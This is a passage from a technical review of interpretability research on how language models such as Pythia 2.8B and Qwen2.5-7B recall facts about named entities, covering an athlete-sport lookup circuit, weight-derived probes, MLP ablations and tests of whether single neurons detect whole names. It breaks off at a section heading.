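To find which components directly affect the answer, the team replaced the output of each attention head and MLP layer at the prompt's last token with the same component's output from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. Each replacement changed only the input to the final matrix, so no later component could react to it. They measured how much this changed the gap between the two sports' scores. Only a few components mattered, and the six most important heads attended mostly to the last token of the athlete's name. By the time these heads act, the stream at the name already contains the sport.

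The most important head is L16H20 (layer 16, head 20, both counted from 0). From the end of the prompt, it attends to the name and writes the sport directly into the stream that produces the next word. It also attends from the name's last token to that same token and writes its result there. The next five heads get much of their effect by copying this result. The input that L16H20 copies from depends largely on the outputs of earlier MLPs at the name's last token.

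When a head attends fully to one position, what it writes is a linear function of the stream at that position. Multiplying the head's matrix by the final matrix therefore turns the head into a linear probe, with no training. Let $x$ be the stream at the name's last token just before layer 16, $\mu$ the average of $x$ over the athletes, and $u_s$ the column of the final matrix that scores the token for sport $s$. The probe computes

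$$\text{score}_s(x) = (x - \mu)\, W_{OV}\, u_s$$

for the three sports and chooses the highest. It replaces everything the model does with the name from layer 16 onwards, including all the heads that fetch the answer. Accuracy falls from 100 to 98 per cent. At least part of the loss arises because the probe always reads the last token of a name, whereas L16H20 sometimes attends to the one before it. The team suspects that some long names identify the athlete before they end, so that the model looks up the sport at an earlier token.

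For much of the project, the team used an ordinary trained probe, which reached good accuracy on unseen names by layer 6. The weight-derived probe is better evidence for two reasons. First, a trained probe can overfit. The stream has 2,560 dimensions, and training on 80 per cent of the athletes provides only 1,200 examples. A linear classifier with more dimensions than examples can nearly always fit any labels, even random ones, so only the remaining 300 names can test it. The weight-derived probe fits only the average $\mu$, so all 1,500 names can be used for testing. Second, the weight-derived probe reads the direction that L16H20 copies to the output, whereas a trained probe may find a direction that the model does not use.

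The probe still depends on the data, because the team picked L16H20 for its large effect on these same athletes. But picking one head out of about a thousand leaves much less room for overfitting than fitting thousands of weights. The team considers this safer than turning every head into a probe and keeping the most accurate one, which could succeed by chance.

### Removing the rest of the network

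Applying the same probe to earlier layers reveals when the sport becomes readable. At layer $l$, the team subtracts that layer's own average $\mu_l$. This is equivalent to replacing everything that the layers between $l$ and 16 add with its average, because the stream before layer 16 would then be $x^l + (\mu - \mu_l)$, and subtracting $\mu$ leaves $x^l - \mu_l$. Accuracy is about 90 per cent after layer 6 and largely levels off by around layer 8.

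Next, the team gave the model only a start-of-document marker followed by the athlete's name, with no other context. They applied the probe at the name's last token, and accuracy dropped only slightly. The model therefore retrieves the sport when it reads the name, even if the text hasn't mentioned sport.

They also replaced the output of every attention layer from layer 2 onwards with its average, which also had only a slight effect. Ablating attention in layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic, but this result is ambiguous by itself because damage to the start of the network disrupts everything after it. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) notes that ablating the first layer gives the rest of the network inputs outside their usual range. The first result is stronger evidence because it shows that the two early attention layers are nearly enough by themselves. Once they have brought the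 name's tokens together, the MLPs can find the sport with no further communication between positions.

The table gives the accuracy of the probe at two depths as the team removes more of the network.

| What remains of the model before the probe | After layer 6 | After layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | about 90% | 98% |
| Name only, no attention from layer 2 on | 85% | 94% |
| Name only, no attention from layer 2 on, no MLP 1 | 81% | 90% |

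The circuit the team went on to study uses MLP layers 2 to 6 and is about 85 per cent accurate. They ended it at layer 6 partly for convenience. Accuracy rises fairly smoothly as layers are added, and the team says almost any end point between layers 4 and 15 would have been possible. They chose a point just after the gains begin to shrink, around layer 5. The team thinks later MLPs only strengthen a sport signal that is already there.

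Strengthening the signal can't be the whole explanation, because it increases the leading sport's margin without changing which sport leads. Between layers 6 and 15, accuracy in the reduced model rises from 85 to 94 per cent, a gain of about 135 athletes. For these names, the later MLPs must either supply the sport or remove interference that hides it. Most of the lookup happens by layer 6, but some of it seems to happen later.

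For names of exactly two tokens, the team simplified the input further. Let $e_t$ be the embedding of token $t$ and $m_t$ the output for that token of MLP 0, Pythia's second embedding table. After removing MLP 1 and fixing every attention weight in layers 0 and 1 at its average, the team could write the stream at the surname after layer 1 as

$$x^1 = \underbrace{e_{\text{Michael}}A_0 + (e_{\text{Michael}} + m_{\text{Michael}})A_1}_{a_{\text{Michael}}} + \underbrace{e_{\text{Jordan}} + m_{\text{Jordan}}}_{b_{\text{Jordan}}} + c.$$

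$A_0$ is the sum of the $W_{OV}$ matrices of the heads in layer 0, each multiplied by that head's average attention from surname to first name. $A_1$ is the same sum for layer 1, and $c$ is a constant. Fixing the attention weights reduced performance slightly, but the team measured this only on two-token names, so the result isn't comparable with the table above. They suspected that a similar sum would work for longer names but did not test it.

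The rest of the circuit, which the team calls the effective model, is a stack of MLPs:

$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \mathrm{MLP}^l(x^{l-1}) + c_l, \qquad l = 2,\dots,6,$$

where $c_l$ is the average output of the attention layer. The linear probe then reads the sport from $x^6$. A sum of two token vectors goes in, and a vector from which a linear function can recover the sport comes out.

### The multi-token embedding

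The team interprets this output as a multi-token embedding. Some properties of a single token, such as whether it begins with a space, are linear functions of its vector in the embedding table. The team hypothesizes that the early layers produce a similar vector for a name made of several tokens. At the last token of "Michael Jordan", linear functions of this vector would recover attributes of the man, such as his sport and his team. The team suggests that producing the vector typically takes the first 10 to 20 per cent of a model's layers, which would be the first three to six of the 32 layers in Pythia 2.8B.

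Producing this vector also requires finding where the name begins. In "the athlete Michael Jordan", only the last two tokens form the name, while "Queen Elizabeth II" is a three-token name. The work on the athlete circuit hardly tests this, because the name either follows a fixed example or stands alone. The dataset also doesn't show what happens when two well-known people share a name. The researchers guess that the model either ignores the less famous person or retrieves a mixture of both and uses later context to separate them.

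The experiments support several parts of the hypothesis for athletes. The sport becomes linearly readable at the last token of the name, mostly within the first seven layers, even without any hint that the text is about sport. Tests on L16H20 show that attention heads then use it. The reduction does not show how MLPs 2 to 6 get from the summed token vectors to the sport, because any mechanism that produces the right vector by layer 6 would give the same accuracies. For example, individual neurons might each recognise a whole name, or the layers might work by hash and lookup.

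The effective model's size makes this hard to settle. Its five MLP layers have about 10,000 neurons each and about 260 million weights in total, which is small compared with the whole model. But choosing one of three sports for 1,500 names requires fewer than 2,400 bits of information, so very many settings of the weights could produce the same answers. These layers also store facts about everything else the model knows.

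*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the circuit independently and found that the result depends heavily on how one removes the rest of the network. It compared replacing the excluded components' outputs with their averages and replacing them with outputs from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. Accuracy was much lower with the second method, at 0 per cent, where guessing would give 33 per cent. The replacement outputs all carry evidence for a wrong sport, and together they outweigh the circuit's contribution.

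Using averages tests whether the circuit can find the sport when everything else is neutral, and Google DeepMind needed only this test to locate the lookup. Using outputs from another athlete tests whether the circuit can find the sport when everything else points to a different one. The circuit fails this harder test, so Pythia must have other paths that carry information about the sport and can change the answer. Miller and colleagues say the failure does not negate the original hypothesis, because the aim was to find where recall happens, not the full circuit. It is also not obvious exactly which connections belong to the circuit. The documentation for *sports players official*, a code version of the circuit, describes the set as "somewhat ambiguous", since the study focused on probing for sports.

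### From sports to other relations

A circuit found with one question might be specific to that question. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied other questions in the same model, including which country a landmark is in and what a country's capital is. They measured how much each attention head adds to the score of the correct answer, and split this into the part from the subject's tokens and the part from the words of the question. They call a head a subject head if the first part is, on average, more than ten times the second.

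Subject heads extract the same attributes whatever the prompt asks. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", at least one subject head still significantly raises the score of "basketball". This supports the multi-token embedding hypothesis, because the sport is available at the name even when the prompt asks for something else. Chughtai and colleagues also turned heads into probes by multiplying their weights with the final matrix, as the athlete study did with L16H20. One head extracted basketball but no other sport. Another extracted several related facts about a country, such as its currency and cities.

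They also found relation heads, which attend to the words of the question and raise the scores of many possible answers regardless of the subject. For a question about a landmark's country, these heads raise the scores of countries in general. The model gets the right answer by adding these contributions together, along with those of MLPs and of heads that attend to both subject and question. The athlete circuit explains only how the model chooses between sports, which is the part that requires knowing the athlete. A three-way probe compares only baseball, basketball and football, so it can't explain why the model names a sport at all. The worked example and the words "plays the sport of" in the full prompt are probably much of the reason.

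Chughtai and colleagues' data are limited to prompts they wrote by hand for which the correct answer was among the model's ten most likely next tokens. They found similar mechanisms in brief checks on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models. Their evidence is mainly about how heads fetch attributes, with little about how the early MLPs produce them.

### Where recall happens in other models

Several later studies looked for the same stages in newer models, and most support the general picture of early processing at the name followed by later transfer to the end of the prompt. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested text models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They corrupted the entity's tokens with noise, then used gradients to estimate how much restoring each layer's clean output would recover the original prediction. In every text model, the layers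 that mattered were the early attention and MLP layers at the entity's tokens and the middle-to-late layers at the last token of the prompt.

The same study also tested how well models recall facts about entities shown as pictures. Many models that accept images consist of a text model joined to a separate image network. Venhoff and colleagues showed 14 image models pictures of entities, kept the questions for which the model had identified the entity correctly, and asked for a fact about it. Eleven of the 14 were less accurate than the corresponding text model was when it read the entity's name. LLaVA-MORE-8B answered 23 per cent correctly, against 41 per cent for its text model. In the three LLaVA models examined in detail, linear probes could not identify the entity well until the middle-to-late layers. The early MLPs, which normally retrieve facts about a name, have already run by then.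 Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B represented the entity early and lost little or no accuracy.

To test this explanation, Venhoff and colleagues copied early MLP outputs from the text model, taken at the entity's name, into the image model. They used questions that the text model answered correctly and the image model didn't. This recovered 35 per cent of the correct answers on average, compared with 16 per cent when they inserted the same outputs at random positions. This is good evidence that early MLP outputs matter for recall in models other than Pythia. Most of the answers were not recovered, possibly because training on images had changed the LLaVA models' own text layers, or because the method chose the wrong positions.

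Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, measured when information about an entity reaches the end of the prompt in Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-2 and two Llama 3 models. He took pairs of prompts that asked for the same kind of fact about different entities, such as the capitals of France and Japan, and copied the residual stream from one run to the other. In early and middle layers, copying it at the entity's token changed the answer to the other entity's in 90 to 100 per cent of cases, while copying it at the last token of the prompt had almost no effect. The pattern reversed in late layers, at about layer 18 of 28 in the smaller Llama model and layer 32 of 36 in Qwen.

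The late result agrees well with Pythia, where the first important head that fetches the sport is in layer 16 of 32. The early result is weaker evidence than it seems. Copying the stream at "Japan" over the stream at "France" before any layer has run is the same as changing the word in the prompt, so it must change the answer. Success in early layers shows only that the entity's information has not yet moved elsewhere, not when the model turns the entity into a set of attributes. Many of the inputs, such as "France", "walk" and "gold", are single words that need little or no joining.

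Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) studied 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* and found a possible exception. They added noise to the subject's embeddings, restored the clean output of one component at a time at the subject's last token, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back. In most GPT and Llama models, early MLPs had the largest effect. In the Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built from Qwen, early attention also had a large effect. They conclude that the Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

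A second test in the same study suggested the opposite. The researchers restored the stream at the subject's last token but kept the output of chosen attention or MLP layers corrupted. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this reduced the restored effect by only 8 per cent for the attention layers that had seemed most important, but by 84 per cent for the corresponding MLP layers. The figures for Llama 3.2 1B were 11 and 89 per cent. Choe and colleagues consider this test unreliable for attention, because information can bypass a blocked layer.

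A third test adapts Geva and colleagues' zeroing experiment to five consecutive layers at a time. Zeroing early attention substantially reduced the share of top tokens related to the subject in most Qwen models and in Llama 3.2 3B, so the difference between models doesn't follow model families neatly. One DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results.

Removing early attention would be expected to have a large effect even if attention only gathered the tokens of the name and the MLPs then retrieved the facts, so such an effect doesn't show that attention stores facts. Removing attention in layer 0 or 1 of Pythia also destroys sport recall, even though the attention layers there can be replaced with fixed sums that contain no information about athletes. Evidence of storage in attention would be that Qwen's heads supply attributes the gathered tokens do not already provide. Choe and colleagues did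 not test for this, so their results leave open whether Qwen models depend on attention for more than gathering.

Other evidence is weaker. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report that early and middle layers mainly support recall in three model families, but the experiments they describe use only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 30 recall questions. Disabling the supposed recall components reduced accuracy by 15 per cent, or at most four or five answers. They also recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, where the name's own representation doesn't appear. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) compared recall in ten languages and found that multilingual and English-only models share the later stages, in which the model moves the subject's representation and extracts an answer. In multilingual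 models, late MLPs and attention both take part in the extraction. In the early layers of seven models from five families, Yona and colleagues found candidates for neurons that respond to a single entity, which is consistent with early recognition.

None of these studies repeats the athlete experiment, which removes all but a few MLP layers and measures the accuracy of what remains. They replicate findings about where recall happens much better than findings about how it works. The Llama and Qwen models also have gated MLPs, so even if five of their early layers were enough to find an athlete's sport, they might do so differently from Pythia's ungated MLPs.

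## Can single neurons detect whole names?

To explain how the effective model gets from two summed token vectors to an athlete's sport, Google DeepMind first tested a simple hypothesis, which the team calls single-step detokenization. It relies on neurons that act as AND gates on two tokens, such as

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{is\_michael} + \text{is\_jordan} - 1),$$

where each term is 1 if the name has that token in the right place and 0 otherwise. Pythia's GELU neurons can do the same job reasonably well. Under the hypothesis, many neurons in layers 2 to 6 each compute an AND of this kind. Each neuron works directly on the name's tokens and writes every fact the model knows about the person, so the layers need no intermediate results.

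### How one neuron could serve many names

If each athlete had a separate neuron, there would be no superposition. The hypothesis therefore lets each neuron activate for many athletes and each athlete activate many neurons. Suppose a neuron should activate for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. Its input vector can be the sum of four directions, for the first names Michael and Tim and the surnames Jordan and Duncan, with a shift of $-1$. A name has only one first name and one surname, so at most two of the four directions are present at once. The neuron then computes

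$$(\text{Michael OR Tim}) \text{ AND } (\text{Jordan OR Duncan}).$$

Detecting only Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would require computing (Michael AND Jordan) OR (Tim AND Duncan), which no single plain neuron can do from a sum of two token vectors. The neuron instead computes (Michael OR Tim) AND (Jordan OR Duncan), so it also activates for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If it detects $m$ athletes who share no first names or surnames, it activates for $m^2$ combinations of first name and surname, of which only $m$ are intended.

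*GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) explains that a neuron with a less negative shift acts as an OR gate, because one matching concept is enough to activate it, while a more negative shift requires two or more. It also suggests that one neuron can respond to several concepts if they rarely occur together, as with names.

A neuron shared by several athletes writes facts about all of them at once, so it adds some wrong facts for each one. The model can still get the right answer because each athlete activates a different set of neurons. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan et al., 2023), the opening post of Google DeepMind's series, describes a combinatorial code in which each name has its own subset of neurons that activate above some threshold. A group of 100 neurons has 161,700 subsets of three, so subsets can identify far more names than there are neurons.

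It is harder to get the facts back out. As a rough model, suppose each athlete activates $k$ neurons, each neuron serves $m$ athletes with equal strength, and the three sports are equally common. For Michael Jordan, all $k$ neurons add to the score for basketball. They also add the sports of $k(m-1)$ other athletes, which fall about evenly across the three sports. The chance difference between basketball and baseball has a standard deviation of

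$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}\,k(m-1)}.$$

With $k=30$ and $m=10$, basketball leads by 30 on average with a standard deviation of about 13, so the answer is usually right. But storing 1,500 athletes this way takes 4,500 neurons, three times as many as giving each athlete their own neuron. With $k=30$ and $m=60$, 750 neurons are enough, but the standard deviation rises to about 34, which is larger than the lead. A trained network could do better by tuning the strength of each connection. The example shows only that sharing neurons involves a tradeoff between using fewer neurons and getting reliable answers, even when every neuron works as the hypothesis describes.

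Google DeepMind had some reason to expect single neurons to detect whole names. Gurnee and colleagues had found early Pythia neurons that respond to many unrelated sequences of tokens. In layers 1 to 4 of Pythia 1B, they also compared how well the 50 best neurons and random mixtures of neurons could classify compound words. If individual neurons had no special role, the two would do equally well. They present the comparison as showing that the early layers are aligned with individual neurons.

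Google DeepMind did not expect the hypothesis that single neurons detect whole names to be exactly true, but stated it in a strong form so that its predictions could be tested. If every important neuron works directly from the tokens, MLPs 2 to 6 must act in parallel, and a single wide layer could replace them. The same neurons should matter equally for every fact about a person, because they are activated by the name and not the fact. The neurons that write the sport for head L16H20 to copy should also compute the AND of the name's tokens themselves, with their own GELU.

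### Cutting the paths between layers

Google DeepMind tested whether later MLPs depend on earlier ones by ablating single paths between them. The team did this for all ten pairs of the five layers. For layers 2 and 4, for example, they replaced MLP 2's contribution to MLP 4's input with its average and left MLP 2's contribution to everything else unchanged. Removing MLP 2's output altogether would not have shown whether MLP 4 depends on it, because the attention heads receive that output too.

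The team measured the accuracy of the L16H20 probe after layer 6 and the accuracy of the complete model, both over the full vocabulary and among the three sports only. They also measured the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer) and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (how far the model's predicted probabilities moved from the original ones). Performance dropped significantly, especially when the team cut paths that start at MLP 2. Replacing a path's contribution with its value for another athlete, instead of the average, gave similar results.

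Loss and divergence changed much more than accuracy. This is normal when many components contribute to one answer. Cutting a path might lower the probability of "basketball" from 90 to 70 per cent, which raises the loss but leaves "basketball" as the most likely answer.

A reader of the series suggested that accuracy might rise gradually from layer to layer because each layer does the same lookup with a different arrangement of overlapping neurons, and the model becomes more confident as these independent estimates add up. Nanda replied that the layers compose in important ways, and that interfering with the connections between them breaks the circuit.

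The damage from cutting the paths is only weak evidence against single-step detokenization, although finding no damage would have been strong evidence for it. MLP 2 might apply a fixed transformation to the tokens, such as always doubling the surname's vector. Neurons in later layers would then have input vectors suited to the doubled version, so cutting the path would disrupt them even if each still computed an AND directly on the two tokens. Ruling this out requires knowing whether MLP 2 passes on information about the combination of tokens or only about each token separately.

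### Nine facts about one person

Google DeepMind found it difficult to collect other facts that Pythia recalls about a large number of athletes, so the team used only Michael Jordan, with nine facts that the model recalls about him, to test whether facts share neurons. One at a time, they replaced the activation at "Jordan" of each of the roughly 50,000 neurons in MLPs 2 to 6 with that neuron's average over the last name tokens of all 1,500 athletes. For each fact, they recorded how much this changed the log-probability of the correct answer's first token.

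This gives a list of about 50,000 effects for each fact, and the team correlated the lists for every pair of facts. If the same neurons supplied all the facts, the correlations should have been high, but they were very low. The only moderate correlation was between the year of Jordan's NBA draft (1984) and a year he played at the Olympics (1992). The team suspects this is because both answers are years, but says it would not have predicted it. Nanda and colleagues also describe a version in which each neuron takes its activation from 64 other athletes chosen at random, which gave little correlation too.

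Suppose a neuron's effect on any fact is the sum of a part common to all facts about Jordan and an independent part specific to that fact. If the effects vary by the same amount for every fact, the correlation between two facts equals the common part's share of the variance. A very low correlation therefore means that the common part accounts for little of the variance. The correlation could still miss a few shared neurons among 50,000 if their effects were modest. The team also checked scatter plots for structure that the coefficients might fail to show, and saw no relation.

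Ablating one neuron at a time can also give misleading results, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for the damage (self-repair). Google DeepMind raises this possibility but points out that under the simple hypothesis each neuron works independently, so studying them one by one should work. A bigger weakness is that the experiment covers only Jordan, one of the most famous athletes in the world. The model may have learned more separate mechanisms for recalling facts about him than about a little-known baseball player. For Jordan, at least, any neurons that detect the whole name seem to write only some of the facts about him.

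### Measuring whether a neuron computes an AND

To test whether the neurons that write the sport also combine the tokens, the team needed a number for how strongly a unit responds to two tokens together, beyond what the tokens contribute separately. They call it the non-linear excess. Let $A$ mean that the first name is Michael and $B$ that the surname is Jordan. For any quantity $f$ in the model,

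$$N(f) = E(f \mid A, B) - E(f \mid \text{not } A, B) - E(f \mid A, \text{not } B) + E(f \mid \text{not } A, \text{not } B).$$

Each $E$ is an average over names. The second term averages over names such as Keith Jordan, and the third over names such as Michael Smith. The fourth term corrects for a unit's baseline activation.

A linear unit that adds $\alpha$ for Michael, $\beta$ for Jordan and a constant $c$ has an excess of $(\alpha+\beta+c) - (\beta+c) - (\alpha+c) + c = 0$. An AND gate has an excess of 1, and an OR gate has an excess of $-1$. Adding a constant to every value doesn't change the excess, as the last row of the table shows.

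| Unit | Michael Jordan | Keith Jordan | Michael Smith | Keith Smith | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, adds 1 for each matching token | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| AND with a resting level of 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The team took about 100 first names and 100 surnames from the two-token athletes and ran all roughly 10,000 combinations. For each athlete, one combination has both tokens, about 100 have only the surname, about 100 have only the first name, and the rest have neither.

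A neuron can have a high excess without computing the AND itself, because its input may already contain one. The team therefore compared the excess before and after each neuron's GELU to see how much of it the neuron added. With ReLU in place of GELU for simplicity, a neuron that computes the AND might have values of 1, 0, 0 and $-1$ for the four names in the table before the ReLU. Its excess is then 0 before the ReLU and 1 after it. A neuron that passes on an existing AND might have values of 1, 0, 0 and 0, so its excess is 1 both before and after.

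A neuron's excess can appear to rise even though the neuron contributes nothing. For example, values of $-3$, $-1$, $-1$ and $-1$ before the GELU give an excess of $-2$, but ReLU turns all four into 0, so the excess rises by 2. The team found many cases like this and excluded them by treating any negative excess before the GELU as zero. They then kept only the neurons whose excess increased, choosing them separately for each athlete.

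Let $z_u$ be the value of neuron $u$ before its GELU $g$, and $d_u = v_u W_{OV} u_s$ the effect of its output vector on the L16H20 probe's score for the athlete's sport. The share of the probe's excess that comes from neurons computing the AND themselves is then

$$\frac{\sum_u d_u\,\big[\,N(g(z_u)) - \max(0, N(z_u))\,\big]_+}{N(\text{score}_s)},$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. If single-step detokenization were right, the share would be close to 1. The median over athletes was about 23 per cent. The team used the median because the excess was zero or negative for some athletes, which makes the ratio meaningless for them. Athletes with a larger total excess also tended to have more of it from the neurons' own GELUs, but the amounts were usually far apart.

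Most of the excess must therefore reach these neurons through their inputs. In the effective model, it can come only from earlier MLPs, because the summed token vectors have an excess of exactly zero. The earlier MLPs must be passing on information about the combination of tokens. This also answers the main objection to the path experiment, that MLP 2 might only double the surname's vector or change each token in some other fixed way. If it did, its output would still be a sum of a first-name part and a surname part and would add no excess.

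The team does not want to rely too heavily on the 23 per cent figure. It is a difference of differences of differences, and the team changed its mind several times about how to set up the experiment and which neurons to filter out. The results seemed robust to these choices, though the team describes this evidence as anecdotal. Unlike ReLU, GELU gives slightly negative outputs for moderately negative inputs. A neuron could therefore compute an AND by giving a negative output for Michael Smith and Keith Jordan and about zero for Michael Jordan. Allowing for this did not bring the share anywhere close to 100 per cent.

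The filter could also make the share too low. It discards neurons whose excess is lower after the GELU than before it, but such a neuron could still help if its output vector lowers the score of the correct sport. For example, it might suppress "basketball" for everyone called Michael or Jordan except the man with both names. The share leaves out this contribution, even though the neuron's own non-linearity produces it. The 23 per cent is therefore best treated as a rough estimate, though neurons of this kind would have to be very common to close the gap.

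### The baseball neuron

The search for name detectors also found L5N6045 (neuron 6045 in layer 5), which activates more on baseball players than on other athletes. Used alone as a classifier, it has a ROC AUC of 89.3 per cent, which is the chance that it activates more on a randomly chosen baseball player than on a randomly chosen basketball or football player. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

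The neuron's output vector raises the score for baseball through L16H20 and lowers the score for football. Replacing its activation with the average raised the complete model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559. If the loss uses natural logarithms, these values correspond to typical probabilities of about 85, 75 and 57 per cent for the correct answer. This is a large effect for one neuron out of about 50,000, though the model still assigns most of its probability to the right sport without it.

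The neuron partly amplifies what the residual stream already contains. Its input vector has a cosine similarity of 0.456 with its output vector, 0.22 with the direction that raises the baseball score through L16H20, and 0.184 with the direction that raises baseball relative to the other sports. Two random vectors in 2,560 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so these overlaps are very unlikely to be due to chance. If earlier layers have written some evidence for baseball along these directions, the neuron activates and adds more.

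To find out whether the neuron does anything else, the team removed these three directions from its input vector and applied the rest to the residual stream. The ROC AUC dropped only from 88.7 to 83 per cent, so most of what the neuron uses to recognise baseball players lies outside the directions it amplifies. This doesn't prove that the neuron looks up individual players, since earlier layers could represent baseball along some other direction that the neuron also picks up.

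On a broader range of text, the neuron probably responds to more than baseball, though the team did not investigate this in detail. In news articles it activated in baseball contexts and, to some extent, for a few other sports such as cricket. On Wikipedia it also activated on "External" in the heading "External Links", and on "goal" in "goalkeeping" after the word "football". The team could not tell which article the heading came from and wondered whether that article was about baseball. A reader of Google DeepMind's post suggested that "goal" might be evidence against American football, since the neuron also lowers the football score and goalkeeping belongs to soccer. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation.

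The neuron fits poorly with single-step detokenization because it responds to a whole category of people and writes one attribute. It can avoid activating for recombined names because three MLP layers have already processed the name. The team thought the neuron looked like the lookup step of a two-stage mechanism in which earlier layers give each name a distinct code.

### Which versions remain possible

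Nanda and colleagues are "pretty confident" that the strong hypothesis is false. Under this hypothesis, neurons act in parallel on the raw tokens and each writes everything about a person. The experiments are stronger evidence together than separately because each covers a gap in another. The excess experiment shows that the MLP layers depend on each other for more than a fixed change to the tokens, but it examines only the sport. The experiment on Jordan's facts covers other attributes, but only for him. For the whole hypothesis to be true, all of these results would have to be misleading.

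Weaker versions of the single-neuron hypothesis remain possible. About a quarter of the probe's excess seems to come from neurons that combine the tokens and write the sport themselves. Individual neurons in MLPs 2 to 4 may also detect names or groups of names and write an intermediate code for later neurons to use. The excess experiment doesn't count against this, because it concerns the neurons that write the sport and doesn't show how earlier layers computed the AND. There could also be detectors that write only a few attributes each, which would explain the low correlations between Jordan's facts.

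A reader of *Fact Finding* proposed an experiment to find out how widely a model spreads one athlete's data. It would retrain MLPs 2 to 6 from their existing weights, with one athlete's sport changed and a penalty on any other change. Repeating this for many athletes would show whether the altered weights cluster in a few neurons. Nanda objected that training can also leave the old fact in place and cancel it with a new one in another layer, so the weights that change need not be the ones that held the fact.

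Neurons can still be useful units of analysis despite the failure in Pythia. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active features. The paper traces subject–verb agreement, on a standard test, to a circuit of about 100 neurons. This result may not carry over to recalling athletes' sports, because agreement follows a general rule while each athlete's sport is a separate fact.

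Single neurons might also be more capable in models with gated MLPs, where one neuron can separate combinations that an ungated neuron cannot. In Qwen2.5-7B, Yona and colleagues found that for 131 of 200 popular entities, suppressing a single neuron selectively impaired recall about that entity. The evidence from the other six models they tested was weaker.

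## Neurons that respond to one entity

The best evidence that a model can look up a name through a single neuron comes from Yona and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2.5-7B. They call such a neuron an entity cell. It detects one entity, and its output vector adds information specific to that entity to the residual stream. It resembles the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one familiar person. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which looks for such neurons in models of tabular data, cites superposition as a reason to expect few of them.

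### Finding a candidate neuron

Yona and colleagues chose 200 popular entities from PopQA, a set of questions about entities in Wikidata. They started with countries, cities and widely known people, then added other entities in order of popularity. For each entity they ran short prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the name's last token.

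Neurons differ in their usual level of activation, so the team standardised the values. Let $a(x)$ be a neuron's activation on prompt $x$, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be its mean and standard deviation over 399 unrelated prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the stability score is

$$S = \frac{\big(\text{mean of } z\big)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}, \qquad z(x) = \frac{a(x)-\mu}{\sigma},$$

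where the mean and standard deviation of $z$ run over the prompts about the entity. The neuron with the highest score in the whole network becomes the candidate. If one neuron has standardised activations of 10 and 12 on two prompts, it scores $11^2/1 = 121$. A neuron with 20 and 60 scores $40^2/20 = 80$, so the steadier neuron wins although it is weaker.

The team used only two prompts per entity, and they note that this can make the choice of neuron unstable. Two activations can be almost equal by coincidence, and Qwen2.5-7B has about 530,000 neurons in which this can happen. Activations of 3.00 and 3.02 give a score of about 900, which is higher than the scores of both neurons in the example. The score also doesn't measure selectivity, because it never compares one entity with another, so a neuron that activated steadily for every famous name would score highly too. This seems not to have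 happened, since the 200 entities have 197 different top neurons.

For 198 of the 200 entities, the top neuron is in layers 0 to 5 of the model's 28. The two exceptions are "Power", in layer 22, and "Saw", in layer 27. Both are titles that are also ordinary words, and "The origin of Power" does little to show that the word is a title.

The score may favour early layers. Early in the network, the residual stream at a name depends mostly on nearby tokens, so changing "origin" to "role" should hardly affect a neuron's activation at "Trump". That makes the standard deviation small and the score large. This can't be the only reason the top neurons are concentrated in early layers. Layer 0 should benefit most but contains only 16 of them, and in several other model families the top-scoring neurons are spread more widely and deeper in the network.

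### Suppressing the neuron

Yona and colleagues tested whether recall depends on the candidate neuron by multiplying its activation by a factor $\alpha$, which they lowered from 1 to $-3$. They measured how much of the model's recall about the entity remained, using its recall for unfamiliar names as the baseline. For Barack Obama, the candidate is neuron 10941 in layer 2. At $\alpha = -3$, the recall score for Obama fell from 1 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump fell only to 0.996.

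The team ran the same test on all 200 candidates. It calls 131 of them trustworthy because suppressing each one substantially impaired recall about its entity without disrupting the model in general. None of the 16 candidates in layer 0 passed, but the automated checks also depend on the neuron's layer, which may have excluded some of them.

Negative scaling does more than remove a neuron. If the neuron normally adds $a\,v$ to the stream, where $v$ is its output vector, scaling it by $\alpha$ changes the stream by $(\alpha - 1)\,a\,v$. Removing the neuron ($\alpha = 0$) therefore changes the stream by $-a\,v$, while $\alpha = -3$ changes it by $-4a\,v$. Suppose the stream normally contains 5 units along $v$, 2 from the neuron and 3 from other components. Removing the neuron leaves 3 units, and the model may still recognise Obama. Scaling by $-3$ leaves $3 - 6 = -3$ units, which also cancels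 what the other components added.

The result is evidence that the direction $v$ matters for recall about Obama and hardly at all for recall about Trump. Yona and colleagues describe it as evidence that the neuron is necessary, but it is weaker evidence for that. The result at $\alpha = 0$ is needed to judge whether the neuron is the main source of $v$.

### Activating the neuron without the name

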